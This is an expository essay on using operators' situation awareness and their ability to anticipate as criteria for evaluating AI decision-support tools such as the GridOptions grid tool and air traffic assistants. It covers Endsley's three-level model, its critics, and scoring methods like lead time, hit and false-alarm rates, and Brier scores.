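# Situation awareness and the ability to anticipate as evaluation criteria for AI decision support in operational control rooms

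## Control rooms, AI assistants and the two criteria

Situation awareness (SA) is an operator's grasp of what is happening in a process, what it means and what will happen next. Anticipation means forming correct expectations about coming events early enough to prepare for them or prevent them. Both can serve as criteria for judging AI assistants in control rooms, meaning systems that give operators forecasts, warnings or recommended actions but leave the decision to them. An assistant can do well in every technical test and still worsen operators' understanding of the process, so an evaluator also has to find out whether they understand it better or worse with the assistant than without it.

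### What the operators do

Operators in a power transmission control room run the high-voltage grid. They keep the flow on each line within its limits, schedule equipment outages for maintenance and, above all, try to prevent blackouts. According to Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, operators can change how the lines connect to one another, how much the power stations produce, how much some customers consume, and what the batteries do. Much of the work happens ahead of time. When operators see a problem coming, they mostly search for a solution by hand and check it in a simulator, according to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020).

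Rail traffic controllers spend their shifts adjusting the timetable. When a train runs late or a signal fails, they change trains' speeds, routes or platforms, sometimes within minutes. The quickest fix is often a bad one because, on a dense network, a local change can cause problems further down the line and later in the day.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart inside a block of airspace called a sector. Their supervisors decide when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones. They can decide up to an hour or two ahead if the cause is foreseeable, but must do so within minutes if a colleague falls ill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies the controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main limit on how much an airspace can handle.

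In a chemical plant or refinery, operators watch temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Automatic controllers hold most of these at target values. The operators adjust the targets, respond to alarms and step in when the controllers can no longer keep the process under control.

Control room operators cannot look at the process directly. A grid operator sees numbers and a diagram, and orders switching actions by telephone. Effects are also delayed. An overloaded line takes time to heat up and expand before it disconnects automatically, and a reactor may take several minutes to respond to a change in cooling. Readings can therefore be acceptable when the process is already in trouble. Serious emergencies are so rare that an operator may work for years without facing one, so a long run of quiet shifts is weak evidence of good performance.

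### What an assistant puts in front of them: GridOptions

Several of these workplaces already have some form of computer advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn and a Swiss railway system that offers routing options. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists a project that will test an AI assistant alongside air traffic controllers. The best-described case is GridOptions, a tool at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid.

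GridOptions deals with congestion, which arises when expected power flows exceed what part of the grid can safely carry. The excess power heats the lines. Operators can relieve congestion by paying power stations to produce more or less, which is expensive. They can also change the grid's topology, which is how its parts are connected. Inside a substation, the lines meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to the next. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically and redistributes the power over the existing lines. This costs little, but there are far too many possible combinations to search by hand.

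Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flows. The tool supports a security check that operators begin on the evening before each day, and it looks 24 hours ahead. It works in stages:

1. The software calculates the line loadings for every permitted topology at every hour of the coming day and drops the topologies that would overload a line.
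2. It strings the remaining ones into strategies. A strategy is a schedule that fixes the topology for each hour.
3. To find good schedules, it weights the operators' goals (low loading, little switching, few open couplers) in many random combinations and computes the cheapest path through the day for each combination.
4. It groups similar strategies, keeps about 20 to 30 that differ from one another, and recalculates those in the simulator that TenneT already uses for operations.

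"AI" here means search and optimisation. Machine learning appears only among the possible extensions.

GridOptions shows the operator a table with a few rows for each strategy. The rows give the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for every hour, with values past a warning threshold in yellow and red. The operator can click through to the individual lines and switch positions. In the example that Viebahn and colleagues print, the default strategy of leaving all couplers closed produces overloads in many hours, and an alternative removes them in all hours but one. GridOptions does no switching itself. The operator chooses a strategy, possibly using information that was not available to the software, and then carries it out.

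The first deployment uses a fixed shortlist of strategies, a choice that bears directly on operators' awareness. The developers judged that generating new strategies every evening would take too long to compute and could overload the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The team instead revises the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through the candidates with the operators. TenneT forgoes some of the strategies the optimiser could find, but its staff already understand the plans on the shortlist.

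### Three levels of awareness, and anticipation

The standard definition of situation awareness, which the American human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995, has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements of the situation, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean for the operator's goals, and level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future. Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows and its outcome, so an operator can understand the situation and still choose badly, or understand little of it and get a good result by luck.

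A real day on the Dutch grid shows the difference between the levels. Grid operators plan by the N-1 rule: the grid must stay within its limits even after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, calculated for each hour of one heavily congested day how full the fullest line would be after the worst such loss, with all couplers closed. These are the values from the early afternoon on:

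| Hour beginning | 14:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 | 19:00 | 20:00 | 21:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case loading | 101% | 103% | 102% | 112% | 129% | 142% | 137% | 131% |

Suppose it is 16:00 and these are the values an operator would see as the day goes on. An operator with level 1 awareness has noticed the 102% and knows which line it concerns. At level 2, the operator understands that 102% is what the line would carry after a fault that has not happened. Every line may be within its limit now, but one fault would cause a small overload. At level 3, the operator expects that by 19:00 the same fault would push the line more than 40% over its limit.

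The last three readings at 16:00 are practically flat. Someone who merely extended the trend would expect a calm evening. To project correctly, the operator has to know what drives the flows in this part of the grid, for instance when solar output drops, when demand rises and which equipment is out for maintenance. Level 3 depends on level 2 in this way, and an operator can have a perfect score on reading the display and still be taken by surprise. (With an assistant in the room, there is also the assistant itself to keep track of: what data it used and where its competence ends.)

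Anticipation requires projecting what will happen early enough to act on it. Mussi and colleagues use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect by the deadline. If the operator wants a new topology in place by 18:00 and arranging it takes 40 minutes, that moment is 17:20. An operator who correctly predicts the evening's situation at 17:30 is too late for that plan. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators think aloud and found that their decisions depend heavily on the trade-off between acting early, when the forecast is uncertain, and waiting for a better forecast, which leaves less time to act. A fair score for anticipation therefore has to account for both how correct a prediction is and how early it is made.

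### Why accuracy and results are not enough

Evaluators can measure many other things. According to CORDIS, the European research project AI4REALNET defined 62 indicators for assistants of this kind. The two most obvious things to measure are the AI's accuracy and the result of the shift, but neither shows what the operator knows.

The software's accuracy is the same whether the operator studies the plan or accepts it unread. The result of a shift depends on the operator's knowledge, but also on the quality of the advice and on luck. On the day in the table, two operators might both accept the same good plan, which involves opening one coupler at 17:00. One has worked out why the plan is needed, while the other has only seen that its row contains no red. On an ordinary evening, all the company's records of their two shifts would be identical.

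If the coupler jams, the loading is at 112%, below the 119% recorded at noon that day, so the second operator has no particular reason to hurry. The first operator knows that the loading will reach 142% in two hours and immediately starts looking for another remedy. The difference between the operators existed before the failure but became visible only when the coupler jammed. Because such failures are rare, an evaluator who relies on results to reveal this difference may wait years and then learn about it from an incident.

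Control rooms rely on the operator as the fallback, so I think the operator's knowledge matters even when the AI assistant is very good. If nobody relied on the operator in this way, a good enough assistant would make that knowledge hardly matter. With the assistants now in use, things can go wrong in several ways.

Advice can be wrong because its inputs are wrong. GridOptions works from forecasts, and its developers acknowledge that such data usually contain errors. Mussi and colleagues suggest that, in an emergency, an operator who trusts the recommendations too much might omit the manual steps that a congested line needs, and the failure could spread into a wide outage.

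An assistant can also miss good plans. Groeneveld and colleagues compared two ways of searching for plans on their congested day. An exact method found plans that kept the worst-case loading below 100%, including some with a single switching moment. An evolutionary algorithm, a common kind of heuristic search, found no such plan in any of the configurations they tried. An assistant built on the evolutionary algorithm would have shown operators a list of plausible plans, all with overloads, and only their own knowledge of the grid could have made them suspect that a better plan existed.

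There are other problems that the system cannot assess. The loading figures in that study come from a simplified calculation, and a value below 100% does not guarantee acceptable voltages or stability. Operators also know of constraints that the software lacks. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed topologies, asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into a list of constraints for future optimisers. Until an optimiser includes such a constraint, the operator is the only safeguard against a plan that violates it.

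User studies do not automatically fill the gap. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Everyone completed the 11 set tasks, most of them without help. Three operators also rated usability at 92 out of 100 on average and workload at zero. These are good results for a tool that has to fit into a busy control room, but they measure ease of use, effort and trust, not whether an operator at 16:00 knows what the grid will look like at 19:00. The zero workload could reflect a clear display or an operator who had little need to think. Viebahn and colleagues also note that the test included no case in which the AI gave poor advice.

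### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process closely enough to take over if automation fails. This can happen to competent and conscientious people. Someone who does a job by hand keeps an up-to-date picture of the process without separate effort, because each step requires looking at something and anticipating what will happen. When a machine takes over those steps, the operator no longer gets that picture from the work itself and is left with checking, which is monotonous and easy to do superficially. SafeTeam, a research project on digital assistants in aviation, describes this problem as well documented and warns that poorly designed interaction can make it worse. The risk is clearest where the machine also acts. At the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, an AI tool determines how much control energy (reserve power that balances supply and demand)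 the grid needs and activates it automatically, while operators keep an overview through regular checks (Swissgrid, 2026). Only testing the operators can show whether those checks preserve that overview.

GridOptions leaves the decision and the switching to people, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. The tool takes over the search for solutions, and searching manually was one way operators learned how their grid behaves. However, it also shows the whole coming day hour by hour, which should help with projection. Viebahn and colleagues recorded the sessions of three operators, who first looked at the default strategy, identified the congested hours and overloaded lines, and only then opened the alternatives. That order gives an operator a chance to understand the problem before seeing any answer. The recordings show which tables the operators opened, but what they understood from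 them would have to be measured separately.

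## What situation awareness includes when an AI gives advice

An air traffic controller who gets advice from an AI has to understand the AI as well as the traffic, and keep track of which tasks are the controller's and which are the AI's. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) names these three kinds of situation awareness (SA). Taskwork SA concerns the process being controlled, such as aircraft, trains or power flows. Agent SA concerns the AI system, including what it is doing, what data it is using and the limits of its competence. Teamwork SA concerns how the people and the AI divide and coordinate the work.

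### One incident, six questions

*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes an assistant for a simulated air traffic control centre and describes how it would handle an incident. The pilot of aircraft A asks to turn left around bad weather. The turn would bring A towards aircraft B, and in four to five minutes the two could be less than the required five nautical miles apart. The assistant, which already has the pair on a watchlist, shows the controller the conflict, the options for resolving it and records of similar cases, in which a descent solved the problem. It marks its recommendation as urgent. The controller, who is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart, has to decide what to do.

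An evaluator who stopped the simulation at this point could ask:

| Kind of awareness | Question to the controller | Source of the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taskwork | How close will A and B come if neither gets a new instruction? | The simulator, run forward without one |
| Taskwork | Which other aircraft would be in the way if A descended now? | The simulator's traffic record |
| Agent | Does the recommendation use A's new course or its old one? | The assistant's log |
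| Agent | How confident is the assistant that there will be a conflict? | The assistant's log |
| Teamwork | Has anyone told A to descend yet? | The radio recording |
| Teamwork | Who has to inform the neighbouring sector? | The centre's procedures |

A controller may know exactly where A and B are and still accept a descent that the assistant calculated from A's old course. Teamwork SA can fail even when the other two are perfect. In Hildebrandt's design, the controller accepts the most critical recommendations with a single action, but the assistant never sends commands to operational systems. A controller who thinks that accepting a recommendation also issues the clearance will wait for a descent that nobody has ordered.

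An operator's awareness of the AI (agent SA) has levels, just as awareness of the traffic does. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that divides what an operator should learn about an AI into its goals and actions, its reasoning, and what the operator should expect to happen. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also lists how valid the AI's data are, how confident the AI is, and how well it can do the job at hand.

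Some of this knowledge changes from minute to minute, and some hardly changes at all. Controllers can learn in training that the assistant tends to misjudge thunderstorms, and that knowledge lasts, whereas the fact that its weather data are ten minutes old applies only at that moment. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, assigns the two kinds of knowledge to different parts of the design. Displays of the AI's present state and coming actions support SA, while explanations mostly cover past events and build a general understanding of how the system works. An evaluator can test this general understanding before the trial, but a question about the age of the data makes sense only during it.

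A single total of all the answers would hide a likely drawback of the assistant's explanations. Reading them takes time that the controller could have spent on the traffic. If agent SA rises while taskwork SA falls, the total may stay the same even though the controller has become less able to manage without the assistant.

### From goals to a list of what the operator must know

A test needs more than six questions from one incident. To find out what a controller needs to know across the whole job, researchers use goal-directed task analysis, an interview method that Endsley developed. The interviewer asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve and breaks each main goal into subgoals. For each subgoal, the interviewer asks which decisions the operator has to make and what the operator would ideally want to know for each one. Researchers list the answers under the three levels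 of awareness, and other operators check the list for gaps. The interviews start from goals because a list based on the current screens would omit any needed information that those screens lack. According to the National Academies, researchers have used systematic methods to derive such lists in many fields, including military aviation and command and control.

Suppose the subgoal is to resolve the conflict between A and B. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*, use a conflict of this kind to illustrate the three levels. What the controller knows at each level serves the decision about which aircraft to move. The assistant adds another decision, whether to follow its advice, and the list grows accordingly:

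| Level | Needed to decide which aircraft to move | Needed to decide whether to follow the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, perception | Position, altitude, course and speed of both aircraft; A's request | The recommended instruction; the age of the data behind it |
| 2, comprehension | Whether the routes cross; how much free airspace there is nearby | Why the assistant prefers this option; whether the case lies within its tested range |
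| 3, projection | When and where the aircraft will come too close | What the assistant will recommend if A cannot descend |

Adding an assistant does not shorten the list in the middle column. The time of the conflict, for example, stays on the list even if the assistant always displays it, because a controller who has to take over from a failed assistant needs it immediately. An item can be removed only if the operator would never need it without the assistant. Any comparison between assisted and unaided trials must also rely on the items in this column, because operators in unaided trials have no advice to answer questions about.

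The method is weaker when the assistant is new, because operators can describe their current job but have to guess what they will need to know about a tool they have never used. Concrete cases help, so an interviewer could ask operators to criticise a prototype's recommendations, as Westerbeck and colleagues did with switching plans. The interviewer should include some bad recommendations.

### Whose awareness to measure

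Goal-directed task analysis follows Endsley's view that situation awareness (SA) is knowledge in a person's mind, and that displays and computers are sources of it. A team has good SA when each member has the knowledge their own responsibilities require. Shared SA covers only the knowledge that several members need. An evaluator who accepts this view questions the operators individually. In SAGAT, which comes from this tradition, the evaluator freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks operators to answer from memory.

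*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) proposes treating awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. In its example, a firefighter carries a handheld gas analyser, which measures the gas level and compares it with a threshold. The firefighter reads the display, recognises a risk and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is in danger and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander never sees the reading. Stanton and colleagues attribute some awareness even to the analyser, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. In their account, the commander, the firefighter and the device need compatible pictures of the situation, not identical ones, and information has to reach the next agent in time.

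On this account, an evaluator studies how information moves. Stanton and colleagues tried their method in land-based simulators of a frigate's operations room. An observer sat behind an officer, listened to the radio exchanges and noted gestures and written messages. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario, picked out the pieces of knowledge the expert mentioned, and drew them as a network showing which were in use in each phase. For aircraft A, an evaluator would use the same approach to find out whether the pilot's request reached the assistant, the forecast reached the controller and the instruction reached the pilot.

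*State-of-Science*, a later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, uses a landing aircraft to show what questioning individuals can miss. The aircraft has to slow from 245 knots to 227, 177, 152 and finally 128, and the pilots change the wing's flaps or slats at each step. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up and mark them with movable pointers, called speed bugs, around the airspeed dial. If an evaluator blanked the dial and asked for the speeds, the pilots probably could not give them, because they know the sequence of wing settings but rely on the pointers for the speeds.

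The speed bugs are a good reason not to test operators' memory for numbers that they can always read off. The argument does not apply well to an AI's forecast. Pilots set these pointers themselves, and the pointers stay in place, whereas a forecast is calculated by the assistant and is lost if the assistant fails. An evaluator can therefore leave out questions about values that would remain on display after a failure, but should keep questions whose answers come only from the assistant.

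The distributed account also allows one agent to make up for another's lack of awareness. This is useful in daily operation, but it can mislead an evaluator because the system as a whole may do well while the controller understands less and less.

Team-level accounts of situation awareness cover both the human and the AI. Gao and colleagues describe each as going through the same cycle, in which an internal model guides what the agent looks for and does, and what it finds then changes the model. The team also has a cycle, in which the members' models contribute to a common understanding, which guides who does what, and their actions change the world that both observe. The National Academies similarly say that the situation models of people and AI should be consistent where their goals overlap, but expect frequent mismatches because people and machines take in different data and interpret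 them differently.

To measure awareness at this level, an evaluator could ask the controller and the assistant the same question and check both answers against the simulator. Agreement alone shows little, because both can be wrong, as when both expect A to pass well clear of B but the simulator shows a conflict. If only the controller is right, the evaluator can then check whether the controller has noticed the assistant's mistake.

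Stanton and colleagues think different problems call for different accounts of situation awareness. They recommend the individual approach for fairly stable tasks with accepted standards and a focus on particular people. Testing whether an assistant leaves operators better or worse informed is mostly a problem of that kind, since the operator is the one who has to take over. The distributed methods become useful when the scores are poor and the evaluator wants to know where information was not passed on.

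### The objection that the concept explains nothing

All of this assumes that SA is worth measuring, which Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) doubt in *Human factors and folk models*. Folk models are everyday explanations that researchers treat as science. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation they trust, but they extend the criticism to SA. They argue that such models replace one label with another without breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

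In air traffic control, this criticism applies when investigators infer from two aircraft coming too close that the controller had lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the event. The explanation adds nothing to what they already knew about the event. Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

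Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments. They argued that SA is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and that evidence can refute claims about it. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, attributed the criticisms of the three-level model to misreadings of it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, largely agreed and stressed the difference between awareness and the decisions and actions that follow. The dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) calls the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked", in reply to de Winter and Eisma, who had relied on it the year before.

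Scoring probes against the true state removes the circularity. Suppose the controller says that A and B will pass seven miles apart, but the simulator, run forward without a new instruction, shows three. The answer is wrong even if B's pilot then happens to turn away. Evaluators can therefore assess what the controller knew separately from how the traffic turned out. They can also test claims about an assistant. If its developers predict that it will improve projection, lower projection scores in the assisted trials count against that prediction.

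A low situation awareness (SA) score shows only that the controller did not know something. The cause may be the display, the training, the workload or too much trust in the assistant, and the score does not distinguish between them. Dekker and Hollnagel are right here that the label "low SA" does not explain the problem.

They are also right that the concept has been stretched. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues used freeze probes, self-ratings and interviews on the same military planning task. The researchers found no significant correlation between the three and concluded that the methods measured different things. A claim that an assistant "improves SA" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the evaluators asked and how they asked it.

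The true state is sometimes open to dispute. A simulator can supply the distance between two aircraft, but deciding whether a sector is close to overload takes judgement, and experts may differ. Stanton and colleagues add that skilled people often work from a sparse picture that does not match the situation item by item. A long quiz about details could therefore penalise good controllers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking only about what matters to decisions, which goal-directed task analysis is meant to identify.

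The objection mostly still applies to accident investigations, because nobody was scoring answers to probes before the crash. Before Air France 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009, for example, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not understand why. Stanton and colleagues trace the failure through the whole exchange of information, which first went wrong between two devices, instead of blaming the pilot's loss of SA. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, takes the same position, and its subtitle attributes the loss of awareness to systems rather than people. That may spread the blame more fairly, but saying "the system lost SA" explains as little as saying the pilot did, unless the investigator can show which information failed to arrive.

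Dekker and Hollnagel's own remedy is incomplete because, until the coupler jammed, an evaluator could not have used performance alone to distinguish the two grid operators who accepted the same plan.

### An assistant with its own model of the situation

Some researchers argue that an assistant can support the operator's awareness only if it maintains its own model of the situation. AISA, a European air traffic project, sorted controllers' monitoring tasks into eleven groups. Samardžić and colleagues translated these tasks into a knowledge graph, a database that also stores how facts relate to one another. Controllers then handled simulated traffic with unusual events, and the researchers identified lapses in the controllers' awareness. The tasks in the graph were sufficient to identify all of these lapses.

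This is good evidence that software can catch the kinds of lapses the researchers chose to look for. It does not show whether controllers end up knowing more, because people who expect an alert may stop checking for themselves.

Hildebrandt uses the term "artificial situation awareness" for ten engineering requirements for an AI assistant, without implying that it is conscious. Among other things, the assistant must follow live data, project what will happen, estimate the operator's workload and attention, and monitor its own reliability. Hildebrandt compares three ways to build such an assistant on a large language model. A model that only answers questions and one that also retrieves documents both fall short, partly because neither follows the traffic as it develops. A group of cooperating AI components with a knowledge graph could in principle meet all ten requirements. Hildebrandt analyses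 these designs but does not test their effect on controllers, and accepts that architecture alone will not prevent complacency. If the assistant's diagnoses are wrong too often, its advice may do more harm than good because people tend to follow it.

The components can also disagree. One may predict a conflict in four minutes while another predicts that the conflict will resolve itself. In the proposed design, a supervising component settles the disagreement before the controller sees the result, and the display shows how confident the system is. The controller doesn't have to settle it during an urgent task, but may never learn that the components disagreed. The system keeps a complete record of its data and reasoning, which evaluators would need to score a controller's answers about the assistant.

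## What anticipation is and how to score it

An evaluator can immediately check an operator's answer about the present against a log, but has to wait for the event to check an answer about the future, and much of the operator's job is to prevent that event. The word "anticipation" also covers several activities that need different tests.

At 13:00, a grid operator sees the flow on one line rising and works out that it will pass the limit at 14:00. This is projection, level 3 of situation awareness (SA). The operator may also prepare for an event that no display gives any sign of yet, for example by looking up how to reroute the power if a storm knocked out a substation that evening. The operator may also act early by arranging a switching action at 13:10 instead of waiting for the overload alarm. Acting early does not require projection, since the operator may simply be following a colleague's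 instruction, and an operator who projects perfectly may still do nothing.

### Projecting, preparing and acting early

In *Developing Asap (Anticipation Support for Aeronautical Planning)*, Lini, Favier and colleagues (2011) quote Cellier's 1996 definition of anticipation, which is broader than projection. It includes evaluating the future state of the process, deciding what to do and when, and mentally testing the possible actions, all to keep the process within acceptable limits.

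The psychologist Gary Klein (2018), in *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, describes anticipatory thinking as preparing to respond rather than trying to predict future states of the world. It directs attention to the most threatening events, which may not be the most predictable ones. On this view, an operator who spends ten minutes preparing for an unlikely substation failure has anticipated well even if the substation never fails. Nobody has settled how to score this kind of anticipation. Amos-Binks, summing up a symposium on anticipatory thinking, lists benchmark problems and ways of evaluating people on them among the next steps for the field.

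*How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) takes a longer view still, treating anticipation as an organisation's ability to deal with developments beyond current operations, such as new technology or legislation. Assessors rate this ability on a scale from "excellent" to "missing", using questions such as how many years ahead the organisation looks. Noticing near-term threats falls under a separate ability, monitoring, so most of what an assistant could change during a shift is monitoring in Hollnagel's terms. A good rating for a grid company's long-term planning therefore doesn't show whether its operators will foresee the 14:00 overload.

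Acting early is the easiest of these activities to observe and also to misinterpret. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) distinguishes proactive operators, who act from their own mental model of the process, from reactive ones, who mainly respond to incoming data. By that distinction, an operator who switches an hour ahead because a forecast turned red is acting early but reactively.

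Evaluators can score projection and early action directly in a trial of an assistant. To test preparation, they can ask what the operator would do if a particular substation failed, then try the answer in the simulator.

### How experts look ahead, and how far

*Planning in dynamic situations*, a review of research on people who supervise automatic processes, treats anticipation and abstraction as the main ingredients of planning. Lini and colleagues summarise a model by Hoc and Amalberti in which operators run several control loops at once, each with a different time horizon. The corrections range from automatic adjustments to a complete rethink of what is going on. A refinery operator might adjust a flow almost without thinking while also wondering whether the feedstock will cause trouble later in the shift, and a test with a single time horizon would pick up only one of these activities.

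Experienced process operators infer more from the same data than novices do, anticipate better, and think about the process more in terms of what its parts are for. According to Amalberti, again as reported by Lini and colleagues, skilled operators also save themselves work by avoiding complex situations where they can and preparing responses in advance for the ones they can't avoid.

In air traffic control, part of this skill is knowing how different aircraft behave. For *Supporting the Future Air Traffic Control Projection Process*, Davison and Hansman (2003) visited control facilities in the United States and Iceland. Controllers handling descents near airports sorted aircraft into propeller planes, older jets and newer jets, because each group descends differently. They could refine their expectations with what they knew about the wind, the airline and the pilot. A trainee without these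 categories must rely mostly on the positions and speeds on the screen. Davison and Hansman also name projection as one of the main tasks in which a controller's expertise shows.

Air traffic controllers look between 30 seconds and 30 minutes ahead. Near an airport, with frequent radar updates and direct radio contact, they project positions precisely enough to keep aircraft three nautical miles apart. Over the ocean, radar coverage is sparse and messages pass through a relay service, so controllers compare when two flights at the same altitude should reach a point their routes share. Davison Reynolds (2006) explains in *Modeling the Air Traffic Controller's Cognitive Projection Process* that, in general, the fewer quick corrections controllers can make, the further ahead they have to project. An evaluator should likewise set a test's time horizon by how long a correction takes.

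Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. In an experiment by Averty that Davison Reynolds describes, controllers judged whether pairs of aircraft would come into conflict and stated how certain they were. They were more accurate and more certain when they had to predict less far ahead. Davison Reynolds adapts a scheme for weather forecasts to divide the future into three regions. In the nearest, the last reading is still good enough to use. In the second, the controller can work out a most likely course of events, and in the furthest, only probabilities make sense. The regions matter for scoring because a correct answer about the next few seconds is weak evidence of projection, and a yes or no about a distant event doesn't show how unsure the operator was.

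Davison Reynolds also scored projection as a distance in an experiment. Ten French student controllers, all close to certification, watched two simulated aircraft on crossing paths. Three times in each of 60 scenarios, they marked where the first aircraft would be when the second crossed its path. The score was the predicted position minus the actual one. The predictions were nearly right on average when the first aircraft flew at constant speed. When it accelerated slowly, they fell behind its actual position by an average of about 1.5 nautical miles at a typical display setting, which is half the required separation.

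The average error for decelerating aircraft was also close to zero, but only because the students placed the aircraft too far ahead in short predictions and too far back in long ones, so the errors cancelled out. An evaluator who scores distances or loadings this way needs the average size of the errors as well as their average direction. Error did not grow significantly with a longer look-ahead, contrary to earlier work, but the answers varied so much even in short predictions that the experiment could have missed an effect.

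Some errors come from deliberate caution. Controllers who are unsure tend to assume a conflict until they know more, which Davison Reynolds considers appropriate to the task. Experienced controllers are also more likely than trainees to intervene when aircraft are converging, apparently because they allow for more variation in speed. If an evaluator marks every unnecessary intervention as a failure of anticipation, the experienced controllers may score worse than the trainees.

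### Lead time, hits and false alarms

Before scoring anticipation, the evaluator has to write down which event counts, where it must happen and by when. Studies of anticipation have often left this out. According to *Beyond object identification* (2024), many studies of train drivers stress that anticipation is important, but few specify what the drivers anticipate or how they do it.

Suppose that line 1 in a simulated grid will overload at 14:00 unless someone acts, while lines 2 and 3 will stay within their limits. Operators log a warning for a line as soon as they think it more likely than not to overload within the next two hours. The simplest measure is lead time:

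Lead time = time of the event − time of the first correct prediction

In the unaided trial, an operator logs the warning for line 1 at 13:25, a lead time of 35 minutes. In the assisted trial, the assistant's forecast appears at 12:30 and an equally experienced operator logs the warning at 12:35, a lead time of 85 minutes. The assistant seems to have added 50 minutes. The time left before the operator must decide is a more useful measure than lead time. If opening a coupler takes 30 minutes to arrange, the last time to decide is 13:30, so the unaided operator has five minutes to spare and the assisted operator has 55.

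An operator can get an excellent lead time by logging warnings for every line at noon. Issuing a warning, withdrawing it and issuing it again can also inflate lead time, so the evaluator should count from the start of the last warning that the operator kept in place. Averages also mislead if they leave out missed events. An operator who predicts one obvious overload two hours ahead and misses nine others has an average lead time of two hours if the missed events are left out, but 12 minutes if each counts as zero.

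Lead time therefore needs a count of right and wrong warnings beside it:

Hit rate = events predicted ÷ all events

False alarm rate = false warnings ÷ all cases in which nothing happened

A "case" here is one line over one two-hour period. The operator who warns about everything has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%, so reporting both rates makes this strategy obvious. But a low false alarm rate can be misleading when events are rare. If two of a grid's 200 lines overload, an operator who warns about those two and ten others has a perfect hit rate and a false alarm rate of only 5% (10 of 198). Yet only two of the 12 warnings were right, and anyone who had to act on them all would waste most of the effort. The results should therefore include the share of warnings that prove correct.

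The horizon can also distort the count. If an overload occurs two hours and five minutes after the warning, a strict two-hour rule counts a nearly perfect prediction as a false alarm. A longer horizon produces more hits even if the operator's predictions are no better. The evaluator has to set the horizon and the tolerance before seeing the results.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

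A warning treats 51% and 99% alike. To find out how sure operators are, the evaluator can ask for a probability for each line and calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. At 12:35, the assisted operator gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three lines. Only line 1 overloads, so the score is:

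[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.137

Nearly all of the error comes from line 2, which the operator thought would probably overload.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an operator believes the chance of an overload is q but reports p. The operator's expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating a risk to look vigilant or understating it to look calm makes the expected score worse.

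It is still easy to misread. On the grid with 200 lines and two overloads, an operator who answers "zero" for every line scores 0.01, far better than 0.137, while missing everything that matters. Scores are comparable only for the same events, or for sets of equal difficulty. Evaluators can also compare the operator with a simple reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (operator's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

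If a third of such lines overloaded on similar afternoons in the past, a reference forecast of one third for every line would score 0.222 here. The operator's skill would then be about 0.38. A skill of zero would mean the operator did no better than the reference, and a negative value would mean the operator did worse. Three forecasts are far too few to draw a conclusion from, because one lucky guess could change the result completely.

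The score also doesn't depend on when the probability is given. A probability of 0.8 for line 1 gets the same score at 13:55, when it is too late to act, as at 12:35. Evaluators should therefore ask for probabilities at fixed times and report a separate score for each time.

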